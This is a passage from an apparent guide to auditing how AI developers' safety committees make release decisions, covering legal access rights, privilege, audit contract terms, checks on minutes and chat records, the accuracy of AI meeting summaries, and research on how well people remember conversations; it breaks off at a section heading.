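Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer should also provide anything else the evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should explain any refusal. This standard is sensible for testing models but too low for auditing deliberations, because a senior researcher may never see what goes to the chief executive or the board. An auditor should ask for the same access as the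 committee's secretary, who handles the agenda, papers, draft minutes and complaints about those drafts.

Companies have good reason to be cautious about on-site evaluators, who will come across trade secrets by accident, take up staff time, and may uncover improprieties that lead to lawsuits. To reduce these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, restricting what they take off site, vetting them, and imposing a cooling-off period before they can work for a competitor. Supervision is reasonable in a server room, but interviewees will probably say very little about dissent if a company representative is present.

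### What Illinois law will open

From 2028, some auditors will have a legal right to company records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's main safety section. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

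The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the law. That provision does not mention committee minutes, but an auditor can make a good case for seeing them. The developer must follow its published framework, which has to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Without the committee's papers, it is hard to check whether such a review took place. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has empowered the senior people responsible for them.

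The right to materials does not expressly include interviews. An auditor could argue that interviews are needed because an organization chart doesn't show whether an executive has real power, but a company could resist by answering that the access clause is about materials. The safest course is to put interviews in the contract, since the developer has to hire an auditor anyway.

To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may limit note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These limits matter more for deliberations than for test scores, because a score of 90% is much easier to remember from one reading than whether the minutes recorded that a member "had concerns" or "objected", and whether the wording changed between drafts. Without notes, the auditor also has nothing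 to show if the company later disputes a quotation. One workable compromise is for the auditor to take notes on the premises and leave them there in a locked file that the company cannot read or alter.

### The European Commission and the attorneys general

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 91 allows it to ask a provider for the documentation the law requires and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary, and can appoint independent experts to help. A provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

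The European Commission should receive some evidence about deliberations without having to request it. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' views informed the decision. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't list the powers the Commission has in competition cases to search offices and question staff on the spot. To check the company's account against the underlying minutes, the Commission would therefore have to request them under Article 91 and explain why it needs them.

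In the United States, the attorneys general of Delaware and California have a particular interest in OpenAI because a charity controls it. Before the company restructured in October 2025, it made safety commitments to both. The commitments to Delaware mainly give access to OpenAI's own overseer, the chair of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), who may attend meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives the same safety information as the company's directors. The Delaware attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in the company's governance, but this does not include a right to read the SSC's minutes.

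For those, an attorney general would have to use ordinary legal powers. California's charity law, for example, lets the attorney general demand records and testimony from the people who run a charity. California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused the company of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The claim about culture gives the state a good reason to ask what people said when they decided to go ahead.

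### Discovery and how evidence travels

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Under the federal rules, a party can obtain any non-privileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense, as long as the burden is proportionate to the case. It can question witnesses under oath in depositions, require a company to prepare someone to testify on listed topics, and subpoena outsiders. An auditor can be subpoenaed too, and its notes on a confidential interview may then go to the company's opponents.

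Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that legal discovery can reveal private communications with a board. In an October 2025 deposition, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo on Sam Altman that he had written for the independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. An auditor who asked the company for its official board papers might never have heard of it.

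Evidence from one case is often useful in another. Once a witness has testified in open court, anyone can use the transcript, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain did with SSC chair Zico Kolter's testimony about requests to delay releases. If a transcript is confidential, a party in a second lawsuit can demand it from the company or ask the first court to relax the protective order that keeps it confidential. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the federal appeals court that covers California strongly favored such sharing when the material is relevant, because it avoids repeating the same discovery. The second court still decides what that party may use as evidence.

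An auditor with no power to compel testimony should begin by searching the dockets of other people's lawsuits. But the lawyers in those cases were investigating other questions. Musk's lawyers, for example, wanted to know whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so a witness who never mentioned a safety objection may not have been asked about one.

### Shareholders' inspection rights

A shareholder in a Delaware company can ask for certain records without first suing over a release. Under Section 220 of the state's corporation law, the shareholder must have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement, and must give a reasonably specific description of the records. Courts used to have more freedom in deciding what a company had to hand over. In 2019, for example, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder in the software company Palantir to see emails because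 the company had conducted the relevant business informally.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The law now lists the "books and records" they can normally inspect, including minutes of the board and its committees, materials provided to those bodies in connection with their actions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. If a company has no minutes, a court can order an equivalent record. To get anything else, such as emails among executives, a shareholder has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

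Shareholders' right to inspect records works badly for safety committees. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG, so it is not a board committee, and the SSC belongs to a nonprofit parent that has no shareholders. An investor in OpenAI probably couldn't get either body's minutes. At Anthropic, the board usually receives the release decision after the fact, so the company could argue that papers sent only to inform the board do not relate to any action the board took. That argument would fail in the marginal-risk cases that the board has to approve. Directors are better placed than shareholders because they can inspect records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, so a worried director may be an auditor's most useful ally.

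### What legal privilege covers

Legal privilege, the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers or material prepared for litigation, can block each of these routes. American law has two main forms. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. An auditor told that a document is privileged should find out which form the company means and check whether the document meets the conditions.

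The leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The general counsel of Upjohn, a drug company, had sent managers a questionnaire about possible payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees at any level, not just senior executives, tell the company's lawyers. But it held that the privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. If a researcher emails a company lawyer that a safety test has failed, the company can withhold the email in court, but its opponents can still ask the researcher what happened in the test and demand the test log.

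By the same reasoning, a lawyer's presence on the committee does not make its meetings privileged. Federal courts in California ask whether the primary purpose of a communication was to give or obtain legal advice. A general counsel who tells the committee that a release would breach SB 53 is giving legal advice, but their vote that the safeguards are strong enough is a business or safety judgment that any other member could have made. When the minutes contain both, the company can usually black out the advice and disclose the rest.

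In principle, copying a lawyer on every message doesn't make those messages privileged. In its antitrust case over Google's search business, the US Justice Department accused the company in 2022 of training employees to add a lawyer and a vague request for advice to sensitive emails. Often the lawyer never replied. Google rejected the accusation, and the judge did not impose sanctions. An auditor who sees this pattern can ask whether the message contains a legal question, whether the lawyer answered, and whether the sender would have written the same thing to colleagues without a lawyer copied.

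In court, a party that withholds documents as privileged has to describe them well enough for the other side to challenge that claim, normally in a privilege log with dates, authors, recipients and subjects. An auditor working under a contract should ask for a log too. The log can show that a lawyer sent the committee advice two hours before the vote, even if nobody outside may read the advice.

Work-product protection depends on why a document was written. If lawyers commission an inquiry after a break-in because they expect lawsuits, the report may qualify. A risk assessment that the company's safety framework requires before every release probably does not, since staff would have written it even if no one expected a lawsuit. When a company runs all its safety reviews through its legal department, it can be hard to tell which documents are protected.

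In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that legal privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations. If the same approach applies under the AI Act, the Commission could read in-house legal advice that an American court would let the company withhold.

### How showing a document can waive protection

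A company may have an honest reason to keep privileged documents from an auditor it trusts. If it voluntarily shows legal advice to an outsider, it generally waives attorney-client privilege, and people suing it can then demand the same document. The auditor's promise of confidentiality does not usually prevent this.

Work-product protection is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), Dow Chemical had given its financial auditor, Deloitte, documents about a tax dispute that it expected to end in court. When the government demanded them from Deloitte, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow had not waived the protection by sharing them, because Deloitte was not a potential opponent in the dispute and Dow could reasonably expect it to keep the documents confidential. The court also accepted that a memo written by Deloitte could contain protected work product, because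 it recorded the thinking of Dow's lawyers.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave its lawyers' bills to a Defense Department agency that audited its contracts, then tried to keep them from the tax authorities. In 1997, however, another federal appeals court ruled that MIT had lost both forms of protection, in part because the audit agency was a potential adversary.

An AI evaluator falls between these two cases. METR resembles Deloitte in that it is unlikely to sue Anthropic. But the court in *Deloitte* relied on the auditor's duty of confidentiality, and an evaluator with a right to publish offers less confidentiality. Regulators are closer to the agency in the MIT case. In 2012, the appeals court that covers California held that a party who voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government loses the privilege against everyone else, even with a confidentiality agreement.

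A federal statute lets banks show privileged documents to federal examiners without losing the privilege against third parties. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The comparison fails on privilege because the statute does not cover an evaluator working under a private contract.

A company's lawyers can also hire the auditor to help them give legal advice, in which case the privilege may cover the auditor's work too. That can suit a board that wants a frank internal inquiry, but it is a poor basis for a public audit because the company can then withhold the findings as legal advice. It is usually better to ask for the facts, test results and safety arguments in documents that contain no legal advice.

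### Terms to settle before work begins

Once the auditor is inside, the company has little reason to widen the agreement. These terms are worth settling in writing first:

- The decision under audit, with the model, the dates and every body involved. The scope should include chat channels and informal meetings, or the auditor may receive only the minutes.
- The employee whose access the auditor will match. "Employee-like" is too loose, since a new engineer and the committee's secretary are both employees.
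- The auditor's right to choose whom to interview, without a manager or company lawyer present. METR proposed private staff interviews in October 2026. Employees should also be able to approach the auditor without telling the company.
- A deadline for each request, a written reason for each refusal, and a named director who can settle disputes.
- A halt to the automatic deletion of relevant emails and chat messages from the day the two sides begin to negotiate.
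- A privilege log, redacted copies of mixed documents, and a procedure for returning privileged material that the company discloses by mistake. Such a clause binds only the company and the auditor, so other litigants can still argue that the company waived its protection.
- The auditor's right to take notes and record exact quotations, with rules on where the notes stay and who can read them.
- The auditor's own security. METR (2026) marks its documents and Slack channels with six levels of confidentiality, lets only the researchers working on a model's evaluation see the model's output, and trains new staff with mock questioning. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material.
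- What happens if a court or regulator demands the auditor's notes. The auditor will normally have to comply with a valid order, but can promise to warn the company and, where the law allows, the people interviewed. Nobody should promise a witness absolute confidentiality.
- What the auditor may publish, including the limits on access.

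## Testing the written record

A missing document matters more if the company had a duty to write it, so the auditor should list what the company had to record, and how long it had to keep each item, before opening the committee's files. Some duties come from the company's own framework, such as OpenAI's promise to document the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Others come from outside the company and are looser than one might expect.

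### What companies have to write down

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it. Its relevant part is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts most of its duties on large developers. Medicine has an older and stricter rule for institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2014).

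| | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53 | US rule for IRBs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance and votes | No express duty | No express duty | Names of those present; numbers for, against and abstaining |
| Reasons | Why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Why the board required changes or rejected a study |
| Disputed issues | No express duty | No express duty | A written summary of the discussion and how it ended |
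| How long to keep records | 10 years after market launch for technical documentation; 5 years for incident records | 5 years for the unredacted text of published documents | 3 years after the research ends |

Companies that sign the EU code also have to "keep track of" their key decisions about risk. But the ten-year period comes earlier in the text and does not clearly cover these decisions, and companies may wait to compile the material until the European Commission's AI Office asks for it. A file compiled in 2028 about a 2026 decision contains what the company chose to include in 2028, even if every document in it is genuine. An auditor should ask for the originals with their version histories, and for a description of how the company searched for them. The code's drafters warned of the same danger with incidents, where information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time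 a company learns that something went wrong.

The code is stricter about the reasons for going ahead. A company may get up to 15 extra business days to send the AI Office its full report on a model only if it promptly sends an interim version that includes those reasons. The AI Office then has a dated copy, so the company can't change its stated reasons later without the office being able to tell.

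SB 53 does not expressly require committees to keep minutes, but a developer must follow its own published framework, so failing to keep minutes that the framework promises breaks the law. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor can therefore compare what the developer published about its reviews with its internal records.

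The IRB rule is a good template for what to look for, though an auditor can't fault an AI company for missing a medical standard. Under the rule, minutes must include a board's reasons for demanding changes to a study or rejecting it, but not its reasons for approving one. With AI models, approval is usually the riskier outcome, so those are the reasons an auditor needs most. Boards can also keep poor minutes despite a precise rule. FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017) lists failures such as missing minutes, wrong attendance, and votes recorded only as "passed unanimously".

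### Listing every decision

The committee's secretary can usually supply a list of its decisions, but a model that never went to the committee won't be on it. The auditor should build a separate list of releases from records that are created whether or not anyone reviewed the model, such as deployment logs, changes to access permissions, customer bills and early-access contracts. The auditor then looks for a review to match each release. The auditor should also compare each approval with what the company released, because the model may have shipped with different safeguards from the ones the committee approved.

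The list also depends on what counts as a release. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a list built on that definition would leave out a model used only inside the company, even if the entire staff had been using it for months.

The auditor should look for releases that had no review, though a missing review may have an innocent explanation. The committee's approval of an earlier version may have covered a small update, or engineers may have returned to an older, approved model after a fault. The auditor should ask which rule exempted the release and check that the rule existed when the release went out. If the company says that somebody approved the release orally, the auditor should record both the claim and the lack of a document.

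### What a sample can miss

Suppose the finished list has 40 decisions, and 4 of them lack a proper review. The auditor has time to study 10 in depth and picks them at random. To miss all four bad decisions, the auditor must leave every one of them among the 30 that nobody examines. The chance of that for one bad decision is 30 in 40. If it happens, 29 of the other 39 places are outside the sample, so the chance for the next is 29 in 39, and so on:

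30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

With a sample of 20, the calculation becomes:

20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 ≈ 0.05

| Decisions examined | Chance of missing all the bad ones if there are 4 | Chance of missing it if there is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 75% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 25% |

A clean sample of 10 is not very reassuring. Even if 9 of the 40 decisions were bad, a sample of 10 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the auditor would recognize every bad decision in the sample.

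With only 40 decisions, an auditor can run the simple tests on all of them. Checking whether a dated approval exists takes a few minutes, so it makes sense to sample only for slow work such as tracing objections. It is also reasonable to study every decision about the most dangerous models and a random sample of the rest. An auditor who examines only suspicious cases may find more failures, but can't use them to estimate how common failures are.

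An auditor who samples from a list of decisions cannot find one that is missing from the list. If the company made 43 decisions and the list has 40, an auditor who examined all 40 would still miss the other three. Those three may also be the worst decisions, because a list that comes from the committee leaves out any decision the committee never saw.

### Attendance and quorum

Minutes normally start with the names of the people present. The auditor compares those names with calendar replies, video-call logs and, for in-person meetings, door records. The minutes might list seven members while the call log shows four. The difference may be harmless, since three people sharing a conference room can appear in the log as one participant, and someone who joined by phone may not appear at all.

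A quorum is the minimum number and type of members who must be present. An IRB with 15 members needs 8, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and it can't vote on research if it loses its quorum partway through a meeting. The FDA guidance therefore recommends minutes detailed enough to show that the quorum was maintained. Members who take part by phone or video must have received the papers in advance.

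Even if an AI safety committee has no quorum rule, the auditor can ask whether people with the relevant knowledge were present for each item. If the only cybersecurity specialist left before the discussion of cyberattacks, the full list of names at the top of the minutes is misleading.

Some decisions happen between meetings. Under the guidance, an IRB chair who acts alone to suspend a study should report the suspension to the full board, and the minutes should summarize the discussion. The chair of OpenAI's SAG can make the final decision, so the group's records are worth checking for similar entries.

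### File times and drafts

The next test compares the timestamps on the committee's files with the time of the decision. If the first version of a recommendation dates from the day after launch, it can't have informed the launch. A decision memo is just as suspect if someone added a paragraph about cyberattacks after a cyberattack had occurred.

File times can mislead, however. Copying a folder may give every document in it a new creation date, and a memo based on an old template may appear two years older than the model. Time zones can also change the date, since many computer logs use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), in which a 5 p.m. summer meeting in San Francisco is logged at midnight the next day. The auditor should convert all times to one zone and work from the version history in the original system, which also shows whether a late edit fixed a typo or added an argument.

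The auditor should also compare each draft of the minutes with the final text, note who asked for each change, and check what happened between the two versions. Suppose the draft records that a member "objected to" internal use of a model and the final minutes record that the member "asked about" it. The member may have requested the change because the secretary misheard. But if the executive who wanted the release requested it, or if it was made after an incident, the auditor should show both versions to the member. If lawyers cut a passage because it contained legal advice, the company's list of privileged material should include a matching entry.

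### How long members had the evidence

Members who received the right papers may still not have had time to read them. The auditor compares the length of the final papers with the time between their delivery and the recommendation. At two minutes a page, a 150-page report takes five hours to read. If it arrived at noon for a meeting at two, nobody read it all in that time. The auditor can also check access logs to see whether members opened the file, but a member who didn't may have read a printed copy, seen nearly identical drafts all week, or run the tests themselves.

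OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an early example of why this test matters. According to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week. OpenAI's preparedness team had warned the then-new SAG that it would have limited time to analyze the results. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of them complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

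OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the timetable. A representative of the preparedness team called the week sufficient but "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests and had evaluators ready in several cities, which helps explain how it finished so quickly. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

An auditor could settle part of this dispute by finding out when the last result came in, when the SAG received its scorecard, when it made its recommendation, and when the model launched. The most important figure is the time between the scorecard and the recommendation, which the article does not give. Two days might be enough for a model that everyone expected to pass, as many employees expected GPT-4o to, but not for one with surprising results.

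The party invitation does not prove that the company had already committed to the launch, because companies plan launches that they may still cancel. Auditors can learn more from the fallback plan. The representative said he had agreed with company leaders in April to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. Messages from April recording that agreement would show that the company had kept an alternative open. It is harder to know whether bad results could have changed the launch if the plan appears only in later statements.

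### Tracing objections and conditions

To test how a committee handled disagreement, the auditor lists each objection and each condition attached to an approval. For each one, the auditor notes who raised it and when, what reply they received, and whether they accepted that reply. The auditor compiles the list from comments on drafts, chat messages and the minutes, since any one of these may omit an objection that appears in another.

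To check whether a condition of approval was met, the auditor needs evidence from outside the committee's files. Suppose the committee approved internal use on condition that monitoring covered every session. A task marked "done" shows only that somebody marked it, so the auditor should look in the monitoring system for sessions from the first day of use.

The most common failure is that an objection disappears from the record. A reviewer comments that a test was too easy, someone on the launch team marks the comment as resolved, and the next draft leaves the passage unchanged. The two may have settled the matter in conversation, or the company may have dropped the feature being tested. A short message from the reviewer at the time, even "fine with me now", is good evidence that the objection was settled. Without one, the auditor has to ask the reviewer and should mark the objection as open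 until the reviewer answers.

### Missing messages and the Google chats

Gaps in chat records are hard to notice by reading, but an auditor can look for them by counting the messages in each channel by day. If a busy channel went silent in the week before a launch, the auditor should ask why. Other clues are replies to messages that no longer exist, suggestions to continue the conversation elsewhere, and a recent change to the automatic deletion settings. Recipients may still have copies of messages that the sender deleted.

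The team may have spent that week in one room, or a deletion schedule the company adopted years earlier may have removed the messages. The person who used disappearing messages may also have been the one objecting, as Ilya Sutskever was when he sent OpenAI's independent directors his memo about Sam Altman.

Epic Games' antitrust case against Google shows how one court treated deleted chats. Google's one-to-one chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on, and Google left that choice to employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. After a hearing, Judge James Donato concluded that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant chats and that this had harmed its opponents, according to the order in Justia's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC et al*. Donato chose a "permissive" jury instruction, which allowed but did not require jurors to assume that the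 lost chats would have hurt Google's case.

The jury found for Epic in December 2023. In a later order, the court described a "widespread understanding" within Google that employees should discuss sensitive topics in ways that would not be preserved (*Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, Counsel Stack). An appeals court upheld the verdict in a 2025 opinion by Judge McKeown (*Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*).

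An auditor should be as careful as Judge Donato, who allowed jurors to draw a conclusion from the missing chats only after finding that Google should have kept them and had lost them on purpose. Where a company had no duty to keep its messages, an auditor can report the gap but shouldn't guess what the messages said. If employees discuss their worries in a channel that deletes messages automatically, the messages that survive elsewhere will look calm, and reading more of them will only strengthen the wrong impression.

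### Why minutes are often thin

Complete minutes can still contain very little, often because lawyers advise companies that their opponents may read them in court. The law firm Cooley's *AI Note-Taking* warns companies against AI note-takers partly because human ones "know what not to include". *Board Meetings*, a post on the business blog Kellblog, gives the example of minutes that record only that a discussion ensued, where a transcript might contain 45 minutes of objections. The post argues that such a transcript should never exist. It has a point, because directors sometimes argue against a proposal just to test it, and a transcript can make that look like opposition.

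Missing notes often have an equally innocent explanation. *AI Notetaking in the Boardroom*, by another law firm, Bennett Jones, calls it best practice for directors to destroy their own notes once the board has approved the minutes. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) recommends the same for AI-generated material. But Skadden (2026) advises companies to preserve such material, like any other record, once litigation becomes likely. California is already suing OpenAI over safety, so the company would have trouble defending routine deletion of notes relevant to that case.

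Thin minutes are therefore weak evidence of a thin discussion. An auditor can learn more by comparing them with the same committee's other minutes. If the secretary normally writes two pages about each model but wrote two lines about the most disputed one, the auditor has reason to ask why.

### What AI transcripts and summaries add

AI tools now transcribe many meetings and draft the minutes. As a result, one meeting can leave a recording, a transcript, an AI summary and formal minutes, all slightly different, according to White & Case's *When every word is recorded*. Lawyers worry, among other things, that an outside vendor's access to the transcript could waive privilege (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings*, 2026).

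For an auditor, a recording is the best of these sources, even if it made some members more guarded. It has the exact words, the tone, and how long the committee spent on each item. A transcript loses the tone, so a sarcastic "great, let's ship it" can look like a vote in favor. Lawyers quoted in ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* add that AI tools take down jokes and inaccurate remarks.

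Summaries are much less reliable than transcripts, and they tend to go wrong where an auditor looking for dissent most needs them to be accurate. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common faults. When several people discuss the same topic, the summary can blur the differences between them. When somebody breaks off or is interrupted, the AI may complete the sentence with material from other speakers. If a safety committee member begins "I'm not comfortable with" and a colleague cuts in to praise the safeguards, the summary could show the two in agreement.

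Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft looked for such errors systematically in *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026). They had AI agents ask meeting assistants questions about 20 transcripts of design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. After each round, the agents focused on the kinds of question that had caused mistakes. A separate AI evaluator, which saw only the transcript, the question and the answer, graded each answer for faithfulness and completeness. The failure rate was 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat.

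These rates overstate everyday error because the agents were looking for hard questions. In a comparison, their method found about two and a half times as many failures as random questions did. Newer models are now available, and the trend suggests they make fewer mistakes. The kinds of mistake are more worrying than the rates. Overconfident paraphrase, unjustified numbers and words attributed to the wrong speaker made up more than 60% of the failures. A paraphrase that turns "probably fine for staff" into "safe for staff" misstates what the committee decided.

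A summary can also cover nearly everything and still contain errors. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, Cisco, 2026) tested three models on 114 meetings. The best scored 0.886 for completeness, but no model averaged above 0.583 for accuracy. White House press briefings were especially hard to summarize accurately, so summaries of committee meetings might be more accurate.

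Summaries can also get names and technical terms wrong. In an example from *OSynth* (2026), a summary assigned a task to "Ryan", who was not in the meeting, and garbled the name of the component involved. The summary got both right when the tool had samples of the participants' voices and a list of the team's jargon. Safety committees use a lot of jargon, so an auditor should find out whether the tool had voice samples and a jargon list, and should check every name in a summary against the attendance list.

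*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that a language model can compensate for some mistakes in a transcript and still produce a useful summary. This makes an auditor's work harder, because a fluent summary doesn't show where the transcript was wrong or what the model filled in. If a recording survives, the auditor should listen to the passages behind each decision and objection. If only the summary survives, it can help the auditor decide whom to interview, but if it records no objection, that is not evidence that nobody objected.

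## How accurate members' later accounts are

When the minutes lack detail and no recording survives, the auditor has to rely on what members remember, often a year or more after the meeting. Psychologists comparing people's recollections with recordings have found that people forget most of a conversation within an hour, but what they remember is usually right in substance. They are less reliable about who said what and when, and about how worried they were at the time.

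### John Dean and the White House tapes

The best-known comparison is *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981). As White House counsel to President Richard Nixon, Dean had helped hide the White House's links to the 1972 Watergate burglary. In June 1973 he gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement describing dozens of meetings. He had no notes or diary, so he used newspaper clippings to remind himself what he had been doing at the time. The statement was so detailed that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had secretly recorded conversations in the Oval Office, and Neisser, a psychologist, later compared the transcripts of two meetings with Dean's testimony.

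Dean met Nixon on September 15, 1972, the day a grand jury indicted only seven men over the Watergate burglary, none of them senior. Nine months later, Dean told the senators that Nixon had begun by praising his work and had been pleased that the case stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. He also recalled warning Nixon that the matter might one day unravel. The transcript of the opening minutes contains none of this. Nixon did compliment Dean later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not remember that phrase. Dean had also assured Nixon, rather than warned him, saying that "nothing is going to come crashing down".

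Dean did much better on the meeting of March 21, 1973. He had asked for the meeting to tell Nixon that there was a "cancer" close to the presidency, and he spent most of the first hour delivering a report he had prepared. He recalled the gist of that hour accurately, but he forgot almost everything that happened after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, came in. He did remember Nixon saying that he could find a million dollars to pay off the burglars, but he placed the remark in a meeting eight days earlier, and the transcript of that meeting doesn't contain it. He told the senators he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it.

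Yet Dean was right about the general state of affairs. Nixon knew about the cover-up and was willing to pay for it, and the senior aides whom Dean accused went to prison. Neisser proposed that Dean had recalled repeated events as a single scene, and called such memories "repisodic".

A safety committee member could make the same mistake. For example, a member might say that the chief executive dismissed a warning about cyberattacks at a meeting in May. The member may be right that the chief executive usually dismissed such warnings, but wrong that it happened in May. The auditor can treat the account as evidence of a habit, but needs other evidence to establish what happened at that meeting.

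Neisser studied only Dean's accounts of two conversations and used no formal scoring system. He guessed that Dean's ambition and the importance of the occasion had made the distortions worse than most people's would be.

### How much of a conversation people remember

In experiments, researchers record a conversation, divide the transcript into "idea units" (the smallest pieces of meaning) and count how many of them a person later recalls. Completeness is the share of these units that the person recalls, and accuracy is the share of the person's account that is correct. If a member's account of a two-hour meeting contains only three remarks, all correct, it is accurate but very incomplete.

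Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) reviewed research on memory for conversation for use in legal settings. In the studies they cite, people recalled between 0% and 20% of a conversation's ideas after delays of several minutes to several weeks. Those studies include Samp and Humphreys (2007), Stafford and Daly (1984), and Ross and Sicoly (1979).

Brown-Schmidt's laboratory has since run two more experiments. In *MEMCONS* (2023), pairs of people had a conversation, and one person in each pair wrote it up shortly afterwards. In *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024), 60 students took part in groups of three. Two talked for five minutes while the third sat nearby playing computer chess, and they rotated until every pair had talked. None of the students knew their memory would be tested.

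| Study | Conversation | Delay | Ideas recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samp and Humphreys | 5 minutes of problem-solving | 5 minutes | 14% |
| Stafford and Daly | 7-minute chat, 128 people | 5 minutes | 10% on average; 40% for the best person, none for the worst |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues | 5-minute chats, 60 students | About half an hour | 30% of what they said, 23% of what their partner said, 12% of what they overheard |
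| Ross and Sicoly | Conversation with a partner | 3 to 4 days | 6% of what they said, 3% of what their partner said |
| *MEMCONS* | One-on-one conversation, 21 pairs | 1 week | 18% for those who wrote notes, 13% for the others |

These figures do not form a single forgetting curve, because the tasks and scoring differed. They also do not cover the delays that auditors usually face. But even in the best result, people recalling their own words half an hour later left out 70% of the ideas.

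The figure for overhearers may be the most relevant to a committee, since each member of a panel of eight spends most of the meeting listening to other people's exchanges, and some will be answering email. Members who join by phone may remember even less. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which 80 students either watched a video of two people discussing a planned theft or heard only the sound. Four days later, those who had watched the video correctly recalled far more of the discussion.

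Most of what people remember is accurate. In the 2024 experiment, about 95% of the recalled ideas matched the conversation, excluding the students' own commentary. *The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020) found similar accuracy for real events after longer delays. Its 74 participants described an audio-guided art tour or a hospital's mask-fitting procedure between two days and two years later, according to Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*. They recalled at most about a quarter of the experience, the Association for Psychological Science reported, but 93% to 95% of the details they gave were accurate, even after the longest delays. Memory scientists had predicted an error rate above 50%, so an auditor can also be too skeptical of members' accounts.

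In TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?*, Diamond writes that this result applies only when nobody has misled the witnesses or asked them leading questions, and when they have no similar events to confuse with the one they are describing. Members of a safety committee that reviews a new model every month, with the same people and the same slides, have many similar meetings they could confuse.

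In Ross and Sicoly's study, only 56% of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. People most often misattributed things they had read before the conversation and conclusions they had drawn themselves. Committee members read long papers before they meet, so a member may sincerely remember hearing a warning that they had only read.

People remember surprising remarks better than routine ones. Pezdek and Prull (1993) found that people recognized sexually explicit remarks better than ordinary ones, especially when the explicit remarks were out of place, and the difference was still there five weeks later. Similarly, members may all remember a colleague who said "this is going to hurt somebody" but forget one who quietly asked how many times the team had run the test, even though the question might have been the better objection.

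For the same reason, if nobody remembers an objection, that is weak evidence that none was raised. In the 2024 experiment, 54% of the ideas were not recalled by any of the three people in a group half an hour after they heard them.

### Who said it, and in what words

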